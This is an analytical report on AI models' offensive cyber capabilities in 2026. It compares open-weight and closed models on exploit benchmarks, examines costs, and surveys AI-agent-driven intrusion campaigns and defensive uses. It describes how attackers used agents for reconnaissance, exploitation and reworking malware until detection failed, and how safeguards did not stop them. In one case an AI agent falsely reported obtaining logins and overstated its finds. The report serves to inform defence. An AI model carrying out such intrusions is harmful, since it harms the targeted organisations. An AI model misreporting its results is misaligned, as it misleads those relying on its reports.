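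The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the results to an American accusation that Moonshot "distilled" Anthropic's models, meaning it trained Kimi K3 on their answers. A distilled model would presumably learn least about tasks the original refuses, such as writing exploits. This explanation is speculative, and an open-weight model from another company soon did much better at exploits.

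Z.ai announced that model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought it dangerous enough to hold back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Vetted security partners tested the model meanwhile. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the parameters under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The vetted users therefore had a two-week head start, compared with the months that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview.

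In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on this measure an open-weight model nearly matched one of the April jumps in less than five months. By then, however, Mythos Preview was probably no longer the best closed model at writing exploits. In July the leading American models wrote complete exploits for about half of the flaws, though this figure is hard to compare exactly with Anthropic's because CAISI counted flaws and Anthropic counted attempts.

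The way Z.ai achieved this may matter more than the score. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Anyone with the parameters, some expertise and enough computing power can do more of it. A downloadable model may therefore become more capable after its release, and tests done at release can come to underestimate its abilities.

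GLM-5.3 did less well on complete attacks. It solved 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 in a test that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that closed models had solved 12 of 12 in another version.

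Memorisation also casts doubt on some of GLM-5.3's successes. When Irregular tested whether the model could find flaws in open-source code, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised a program may identify a known flaw in it without being able to find a new one. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is weaker than its rivals, since they may do the same, but it is a reason to trust tests on new software more than tests on published flaws.

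By late 2026 there were several estimates of the lag. The Straits Times reported one of about four months from NIST, CAISI's parent body.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
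| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST, in The Straits Times | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag for the same model differ by two or three months, depending on the test. AISI has measured a reduction of about the same size since 2025, so comparing different organisations' figures is not a reliable way to identify a trend. AISI's own figures are better evidence that the lag shrank, because AISI used similar tests both times.

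CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, but that estimate covers five subjects, including mathematics and natural science as well as cyber. Before using a lag for "Chinese AI" in an argument about hacking, it helps to check which subjects it covers.

### What the lag means in task length

To get a rough idea of how much more a closed model can do, we can combine the lag in months with AISI's estimate that the cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model completes reliably, doubles every 4.7 months. If the lag is *L* months, the best closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of 2^(*L*/4.7).

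The factor is 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, for a lag of 4 months, and about 2.8 for a lag of 7 months. So if an open-weight model could reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, the best closed model could reliably do tasks that take an expert about 1 hour 50 minutes if the lag is 4 months, or about 2 hours 50 minutes if it is 7 months.

This is only an illustration, because AISI did not calculate the lag from time horizons, and the 7-month figure came from a cyber range, whereas the doubling time came from short, separate tasks. The formula also assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. An attacker may care more about whether a model can do one particular thing, such as turn a crash into a working exploit, than about whether it can handle tasks twice as long. In July, Kimi K3 could not turn a crash into a working exploit for any of the Chrome flaws.

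The formula shows why a shorter lag need not mean a smaller gap in task length. At the same doubling time, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months gives a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, so the gap would have narrowed. But if the closed models' horizon now doubled every three months, a lag of 4 to 7 months would give a factor of 2.5 to 5, slightly more than in 2025.

### Claims that open-weight models have caught up

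In November 2026 Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, published a test in which an open-weight model from DeepSeek came close to one that OpenAI offers only to vetted customers. The models had to break into a simulated company network through a public website and, in a second simulation, compromise one company's network to get into another's. The OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, which Vals used through Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's met 73%, according to Mediafax's account of an article in WIRED. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

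The Geek reports that the percentages are averages over the two scenarios, so the scores in the easier scenario can be estimated. GPT-6 Sol's 27 of 31 in the harder scenario is 87%, so its average of 81% implies about 75% in the easier one. DeepSeek's 21 of 31 in the harder scenario is 68%, and its average implies about 78% in the easier one. On these figures, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier scenario, and OpenAI's whole advantage came from the harder one. It is odd that GPT-6 Sol did better in the harder scenario, so the counts and the averages may come from different runs. Mediafax does report, though, that DeepSeek sometimes matched or slightly beat the OpenAI model, and that the differences became clearer in the harder scenario.

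The result supports only the claim that an open-weight model can do much of what a restricted model can do on two simulated networks. It does not show that open-weight models match the best closed models, because Vals compared DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol, not with GPT-6 Astra, which had already solved AISI's hardest range. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber by then. A fairer test would give DeepSeek or GLM-5.3 the network that Astra took over but GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

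Open-weight models led in a second test, by the Israeli company A Security. The company sells security testing by AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It generated web applications, which no model could have seen in training, with planted flaws and realistic defences, and ran seven models inside its own system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and the other closed models, from OpenAI, xAI and Google, found fewer. Only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once in three runs.

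Each application had 14 flaws, so the winner's lead of 93% to 86% was one flaw, 13 against 12. The test also left out Anthropic's models and Astra, and if A Security used the ordinary versions of the closed models, safeguards may have lowered those models' scores.

The main problem is that the test was too easy to separate the best models. Models with the same near-perfect score may still differ greatly in ability. FrontierCyber is hard enough to show more of that difference, partly because nobody tells the model where to look, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains. Kimi K3 solved none of FrontierCyber's challenges, and even Astra solved fewer than half. A Security's result still shows that a downloaded model can find common flaws in ordinary websites, which is all that many real attacks require.

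### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Some researchers think much of the capability was widely available even before GLM-5.2. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, said it had found thousands of zero-days, and described a few in detail. By 9 April, Fort had argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs flaws.

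He took a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, extracted the function that contained it, and gave that function to eight models to assess. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, several recovered part of it, and one assessed the code as secure.

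Showing a model the right function removes most of the search. At the company with the invoice flaw, a reviewer who sees only the invoice function, and is told that the file name comes from a stranger, has a good chance of noticing that the code never checks it. But the company's software might have 10,000 functions, 5 of which contain serious flaws. If a model caught all 5 but also raised a false alarm on one safe function in ten, the company's staff would receive about 1,000 reports, of which 5 would be real.

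False alarms were common. When Fort later gave seven models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, only one judged it safe every time, and three reported a flaw in all three of their attempts. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would also have flagged the original function, so the score of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks.

The software security company Semgrep tested the search problem more directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, three closed and two it classes as open-source, the whole file containing each flaw, with eight attempts per model at each flaw. Only 1 of the 40 attempts at the OpenBSD flaw named the right function as its main finding, and only 2 of the 40 at the FreeBSD flaw did. When Semgrep gave the models only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw in all eight attempts, and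 the open-source model Qwen 3.6-plus identified it in most of its attempts. A real search would be harder, because a whole codebase is far larger than a single file.

The closed models in this experiment also failed on whole files, so the gap in April was between Mythos Preview and every other model that people had tried, open or closed. Part of the difference may come from the harness, because Semgrep used a simple prompt while Anthropic let Mythos Preview run code and test its ideas.

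Fort agrees that his models had hints and no tools, but he argues that a good system around the model can do the searching and checking, so that cheap models can look everywhere. AISLE's record gives this some support. In one FreeBSD release cycle, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities credited Anthropic and AISLE with 3 flaws each. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts more than 200 catalogued flaws that the company found with widely available models or models derived from open-source ones.

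This is better evidence than the test on single functions, because these were new flaws in real software. But it is AISLE's own account of their work, and "widely available" includes closed models that anyone can pay for. Others have had similar results. Aspen Digital report that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a harness. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) makes a similar claim for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, but finds that using these abilities reliably is still the hard part.

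So a skilled team could already find serious flaws in April without Mythos Preview. This does not mean that anyone could, because the team used its expertise to build the harness and to sort real flaws from false ones. But harnesses can spread too, and someone who downloads a good one benefits from some of that expertise without having to learn it.

### What the models cost to run

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, although the saving depends heavily on the model.

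| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, one range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, one narrow task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6), $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2), $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Vals, one attempt, in Mediafax | $17 to $46 (GPT-6 Sol) | $2 to $3 (DeepSeek) |
| A Security, one confirmed flaw, in Infosecurity Magazine | $9.54 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to $31.85 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $0.81 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), $10.49 (GLM-5.3) |

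For the narrow tasks, AISI compared Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek models account for most of the large savings. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as the Opus models in a cyber range run, and GLM-5.3 cost slightly more per flaw than the cheapest closed model in A Security's test. The savings also depend on which closed model is used for comparison. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

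These prices were also calculated differently. AISI used the developers' advertised prices for the open-weight models but ran the models through other providers. A Security counted only the cost of the four agents that did the exploiting, so a full scan would cost more.

Low prices make repeated attempts affordable. Suppose a cheap model has a 10% chance of success at some task on the attacker's own copy of the software. Over 22 attempts, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price for a range run, all 22 would cost about $26, less than a third of the price of one Opus run. But repetition does not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

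### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals were interested in the downloadable models. In June 2026 users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios. But he also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen in real attacks "just aren't that good right now". Both remarks appear in GuidePoint Security's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. He spoke two months before GLM-5.3, so his judgement of quality may be out of date.

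The clearest incidents were still firsts or rare cases. Aspen Digital lists a May attack, stopped by Google, that used a zero-day exploit Google believes someone wrote with AI. In July the security company Sysdig reported what it assessed as the first documented ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent from start to finish. During the attack, the agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds without human direction.

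Neither case shows that criminals routinely use the strongest abilities described in this section, such as taking over a company network without human help. Investigators may also miss much of the criminal use of these models, because an exploit written by a model can look much like one written by a person, and a criminal who runs a model on private machines leaves no record with its developer.

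## What attackers gain

AI gives attackers four main advantages: they need less skill, can each attack more targets, can exploit a flaw sooner after its fix appears, and spend less on each attempt. Some of the best evidence comes from logs of AI sessions that attackers sometimes mistakenly leave on servers other people can read. AI companies also publish cases from accounts they have banned. The logs come mostly from careless attackers, and the companies can't see anyone who runs a downloaded model in private, so both sources probably miss the most competent attackers.

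### Less skill

Attackers once had to recognise the software on a server, look up its flaws, adapt an exploit and interpret the error messages when it failed. An AI agent, a model equipped with tools, can now do much of this from a vague request.

In 2026 a man with little apparent expertise used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. He ran the agents from a server he had hacked. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the man's whole working directory and gave it to the security researchers at OALABS. The directory held records of more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

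Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a man who typed instructions such as "recon this" to an AI agent. The agent then looked for exposed services and possible flaws, wrote and ran exploits, checked that it had access, and copied passwords and other data. After each break-in, it wrote a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth.

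The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, at least one generation behind the best models, so keeping the newest models from him would not have prevented these break-ins. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the attacker could now do the same with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6, though this is a judgement rather than a test result.

The agents made up for much of the attacker's lack of technical skill, but he may have earned nothing. They gave him a list of ways to make money, including extortion and selling access, and the logs contain no sign that any of them worked. He was also careless enough to ask Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it.

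One man's success is weak evidence of how much AI helps a typical novice. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports an experiment in which researchers gave AI tools to half of a group of people with varying skills. In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of three whole attacks. AI may still have helped, and the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, dated from 2025. Participants also had to complete a particular attack, whereas a criminal who gets stuck at one company can try another.

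Novices gain most from the lower skill requirement, and state services gain least, because they already employ experts. Criminal groups can also buy tools that less skilled people have built with AI. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals with limited programming knowledge created with AI and rented to others. Within six months of its launch, it had affected 10,000 organisations in 120 countries. Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September 2026.

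### More targets per operator

A human attacker can work on only a few systems at once. With AI agents, an operator can give a target to a lead agent, which splits the job into tasks and passes them to other agents working in parallel. The operator has to step in only for important decisions.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the best-known early case, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen logins on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from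 reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator, assuming that the shortest times go together and so do the longest. The operator could in principle have supervised that many jobs at once.

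The real number was probably lower. Claude reported obtaining logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Somebody also had to build the system that coordinated the agents. Outside researchers noted that the campaign still needed significant human work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

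The figure of 80 to 90% also understates how much the people mattered, because in their few minutes of work they made every decision to go further. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own model. It seems fair to call most individual steps automated, but not the whole campaign.

A year later, another group attacked on a larger scale. The security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, an espionage group it links to China, attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a system of agents that ran mostly on DeepSeek. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that hacking by hand typically involves up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), though agents may waste a larger share of their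 commands.

It is less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations. It told CyberScoop that about 140 organisations were victims, but that count includes break-ins in which it has only moderate confidence.

The operator still gave instructions at decision points and sometimes supplied the access. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a directory taken from the victim's mail server in 2022. The agent read mailboxes using authentication keys from the directory, which the victim had probably never changed.

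Criminals can profit from scale more easily than a state intelligence service that wants one particular secret, because they can make money from whichever targets are weak. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents in an operation that scanned millions of targets for one web flaw and exploited it more than 900 times. The attacker then had to sort through the victims and check the stolen data.

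Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attack by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Across its cases, though, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the attacks, so someone who breaks into 900 systems may have time to profit from only a few.

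### Less time after a fix

After every patch, attackers race to exploit the flaw before defenders install the fix. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in less than an hour, but criminals may not be as fast in practice.

Real attacks come quickly, but AI's part in that is hard to establish. CrowdStrike (2026) looked at flaws with public proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit them. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of the code's release. These attackers could copy the published code, so they may not have needed an AI model.

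Hacking attempts surged into the millions in October after critical flaws in the programming language PHP were disclosed. It is unclear whether they used AI, according to The Straits Times.

AI had, however, helped security companies find the PHP flaws, and this may also put defenders under pressure. CrowdStrike's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, think frontier models are probably adding to the number of disclosed flaws. Defenders would then have more fixes to install in the same short time.

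A fast exploit is useless if the target's settings block it. In July 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks described a Chinese-speaking attacker who had connected an agent to a DeepSeek model. The agent searched for critical flaws and public exploit code, then chose which flaws to try. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that all three of the agent's autonomous attempts failed, two because the software required a login and one because automatic login was off. Working by hand, the attacker stole data through one flaw and ran commands through another, but did not fully compromise any intended target.

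Well-organised criminals and state services gain most from speed, because they already have servers, targets and people ready. CrowdStrike saw two groups linked to China launch attacks within 24 hours after a critical web flaw was disclosed. A novice might get an exploit just as quickly but not know what to do with the access it gives.

### Cheaper attempts

A failed attempt used to take skilled labour, but with an agent it mostly uses tokens, so attackers can tolerate more failures. A campaign against government systems in Asia relied heavily on being able to fail often. It ran for four days in early July 2026 and became public in August.

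The Israeli security company Dream discovered the campaign through an online archive of 1,395 files. Up to eight agents worked at once. The system ranked possible ways in, and when one failed, it assigned an agent to search the internet for another. It mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tom's Hardware. The agents then scanned other targets, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

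Dream did not name the victim, but a person with knowledge of the incident told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan. Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group or country, but it considered a link to China highly probable because the operators' messages were in Simplified Chinese.

The campaign was less automatic than the first headlines implied. Dream called it "near-autonomous" and said the operators must have carefully adjusted the agents to the task, improved their coordination and tuned their decision rules. Once running, the system could change its methods without human help.

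The case is also weak evidence about open-weight models. Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used, although some coverage reported that they used open-source models. Only the two agent systems, Hermes and OpenClaw, are known to be open-source, and they can work with different models. Safeguards failed to stop the operators in this campaign, in GTG-1002 and in the OALABS case.

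The agents got in through ordinary mistakes. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck lists exposed development systems, data that anyone could request without logging in, and passwords made from employee numbers. One service didn't check the signatures on login tokens, so it would have accepted forged ones. A patient human could have found all of these mistakes, but would have had to spend time on every attempt that failed.

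Attackers can keep AI agents working on an intrusion for very little money. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $17 at the $1.19 per 100 million tokens that AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The group may have paid more, because it also used a second commercial model. Some attackers pay nothing. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic points out that stolen keys also make the activity look like the legitimate customer's.

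Lower costs can make small companies worth attacking. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of bringing in $20,000, for an average return of $400. A criminal would not spend $2,000 of a specialist's time on it, but might well spend $20 on an AI agent. This only works for criminals who can collect the money. A group that already knows how to negotiate a ransom or sell stolen data can use cheap agents straight away, while a novice may steal data and be unable to find a buyer.

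State services gain in a different way, because failed attempts during development also take less effort. A group that Anthropic links to Chinese-speaking operators in Hunan had agents repeatedly examine network equipment software, suggest possible flaws, write exploits and test them on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company, so they were not typical novices.

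Another group, whose activity resembles that of the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to test whether security products could detect its malicious programs. When a product detected one, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer did. This undermines defences that rely on recognising known malicious programs, but it is less useful against a security team that notices an employee's account copying thousands of emails at night.

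### Getting in and getting further

Breaking into a system is often easier for a model than what comes after. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested 10 frontier models and published its results in August 2026. All 10 broke into the test system, a step Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half then struggled to consistently steal logins and move between systems.

The difference makes sense because a known flaw in a public service often has a published description and perhaps an exploit to copy, and the model gets immediate feedback on whether the exploit works. Inside the network, it has to work out which machine matters, which login opens it and whether an earlier step went wrong. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, points out that models learn from public vulnerability reports, which are less useful here than an organisation's internal data, such as how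 its network is set up. He thinks this also helps explain why models tend to fall for decoys.

The American consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models in its first round, scoring them from the network's own logs. Seventeen got into the network, but only one could carry out the full attack chain (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). Booz Allen uses the results to argue for faster American development of offensive AI, so it benefits if they sound alarming, but the order of difficulty matches Ensign's.

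Neither result rules out effective use of AI in the later stages. Ensign's finding describes a group of models, and the best ones can do much better than the group as a whole. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra started without a login and gained control of the research systems in every completed run.

Agents can also be fast at these stages when they succeed. The security company Kaspersky describes a campaign against schools or universities in Africa and Latin America in which people broke in by hand through a database server and installed the agent later. The agent spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, moving to other machines, collecting logins and exporting a database took less than an hour in total. Help Net Security reports that the attackers controlled administrator accounts within three to four days of installing the agent.

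According to The Straits Times, Microsoft reported on 1 October 2026 that AI had cut the time attackers need to steal data, find logins and move deeper into a network from days to minutes. Palo Alto Networks reported a less dramatic gain for one whole break-in, in which an attacker used frontier AI to breach a company network in under 10 hours, a job it estimated would have taken several people about two weeks. Both companies sell security products, their figures are estimates, and attackers who succeed quickly in one network may still fail often in others.

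How much an unreliable agent helps depends on what the attacker wants. If it completes the later stages in one network out of ten, a criminal who attacks 200 companies still succeeds against about 20. A spy who needs one particular ministry has a 10% chance and may alert the ministry by failing. Vapor Panda's operator seems to have worried about being noticed, and in one case told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software.

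### Whether AI has only strengthened old tactics

Security researcher Saxe argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026) that AI had so far mostly strengthened existing tactics, especially reconnaissance and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). He cited threat intelligence from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by the NCSC. He saw no sign of the sudden crisis that supporters of restrictions seemed to expect, and added that skilled teams could already penetrate any organisation they wanted.

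Later evidence supports him on technique. Anthropic reported in September that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new method. The attackers used stolen logins, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing. Some also found new flaws, but searching for them is an old tactic. The French-speaking hacktivist, for example, found an undocumented flaw in WordPress and used it to create administrator accounts.

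His emphasis on reconnaissance and social engineering now looks out of date, because agents carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations Anthropic described. There was also evidence of this shift before July. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) covers an analysis of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Banned accounts are not a fair sample, because Anthropic may find it easier to spot people writing malware than people looking up a company's staff. Anthropic concluded from the same accounts that the ability to coordinate AI, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

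CrowdStrike's figures suggest that attacks using AI agents have become much more common. Meyers told SiliconANGLE in September that the company had tracked about 26 adversaries using agents in 30 days, more than in the whole year before. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks using agents in September and 126 in October before the month had ended. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and a single campaign like Vapor Panda's could account for much of October's total.

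These attacks need not come from new groups, because existing groups can use AI to attack more often. CrowdStrike added 24 adversaries to its list in 2025, but the number of adversaries did not grow faster than before, according to CSO Online's *The rise of the evasive adversary* (2026).

Saxe also thought attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, whose developers can watch and block them. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat intelligence group, found that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But their evidence is skewed toward closed models, because Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on the prompt logs that cloud-based models leave behind. Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek fits Saxe's view better, while the OALABS attacker and the ShinyHunters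 affiliates used closed models successfully. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the attackers it caught used weaker ones.

In June the heads of the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. The cases since July support the warning on speed and scale, but less well on sophistication, unless that includes coordinating many agents.

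In December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (relayed in Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). If the account is right, AI agents have helped attackers get into networks that should be among the better defended. But state hackers might have got in without AI, and it is unclear from the account how much of the work ARTEX did.

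None of these counts measures money lost or services interrupted, so they cannot establish whether the crisis Saxe doubted has begun. A more automated attack is also not necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic described in September, a person directed every step.

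## What defenders gain, and what holds them back

The attackers that Anthropic and Dream described in 2026 mostly got in through weaknesses the victims could have fixed. A model that helps an attacker find such a weakness can also help the owner find it first. But the owner still has to fix it, and fixing weaknesses has sped up much less than finding them.

### What a model can do for a defender

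A flaw is easiest to remove before the program is released. If a model had read the invoice feature on the day the programmer wrote it, the company could have added the missing check before shipping. Attackers would then have had no patch to compare with the flawed version. OpenAI uses its coding agent Codex and other tools to check changes to its own code in this way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

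This doesn't help with code that is already in use, some of which is decades old. Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and many of the other flaws it found were 10 or 20 years old. By June 2026, OpenAI's models had found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and 34 flaws in FreeBSD, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone could have read this code for decades, including attackers, who would have had no reason to report what they found.

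A model can also write the fix and then test it by attacking it. Suppose the company repairs the invoice feature by rejecting the characters for "go up one folder". A browser can send the same characters in several encoded forms, and a hurried programmer may block only one. A model can try all the others in minutes. OpenAI still wants human experts to steer the revisions, and believes AI-written patches can then be correct and fit a project's coding style, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*.

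Using AI to sort alerts is less glamorous than its other defensive uses but may matter just as much. Security software raises many alarms, most of them harmless, and an analyst who has to check every one will be late to reach a real attack. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all initial alerts before a person sees them, and some detections trigger a limited automatic response. People still make the decisions with serious consequences, which seems wise because a model could miss an intruder by dismissing a real alarm, or cause the same disruption as an attacker by shutting down a server unnecessarily. OpenAI advises other organisations to start with scans that change nothing.

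Finally, defenders can have a model attack their own network to find configuration errors, accounts with too many permissions and unintended connections, such as the router mistake in Zero Energy that AISI's designers had missed. Horizon3 sells this kind of automated attack as a service, and one of its customers is a hospitality company in Singapore with 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times. A company of that size could hardly afford to hire human penetration testers every week.

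### When the defender's advantages are real

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had an AI agent check his personal website. It found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes and spent another hour dealing with them. Brockman had the code, was free to change it, and had one of the best models available. Few defenders have all three advantages.

A company that keeps its source code private has an advantage over attackers, who have to work from the compiled program. But this advantage is shrinking, since Mythos Preview could already build exploits from compiled Windows programs, and it doesn't exist for open-source software. Knowledge of one's own network is probably a more durable advantage. The owner can give a model the network plan, the list of accounts and the logs, while an intruder has to discover them step by step.

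Authority to change the system matters most, and it is often divided. The company that wrote the web server can repair the invoice flaw, but its customers have to install the repair on their own machines. If the company has gone out of business, the customers can't write the repair themselves. Some owners have also lost administrative access to their machines. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to patch such machines by breaking in through a vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

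Anthropic and OpenAI give organisations they have vetted first access to their models. This is an advantage only while attackers have nothing as good, which was clearly the case in April 2026. By the end of August, much of the advantage in exploit writing had gone, at least against attackers with the computing power to run GLM-5.3.

Other people may also find the same flaw without the restricted model. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two PHP flaws disclosed in October, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both. Both companies were defenders, but a criminal could also have found the flaws.

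### The 13 firms with Mythos Preview

The best evidence on how much early access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 of them: the 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, which could not have joined because Anthropic bars Chinese firms from all its models. For each firm, he counted the vulnerabilities in its products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

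The method is called difference-in-differences. It asks how much more the 13 firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did. If *N* is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, then

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

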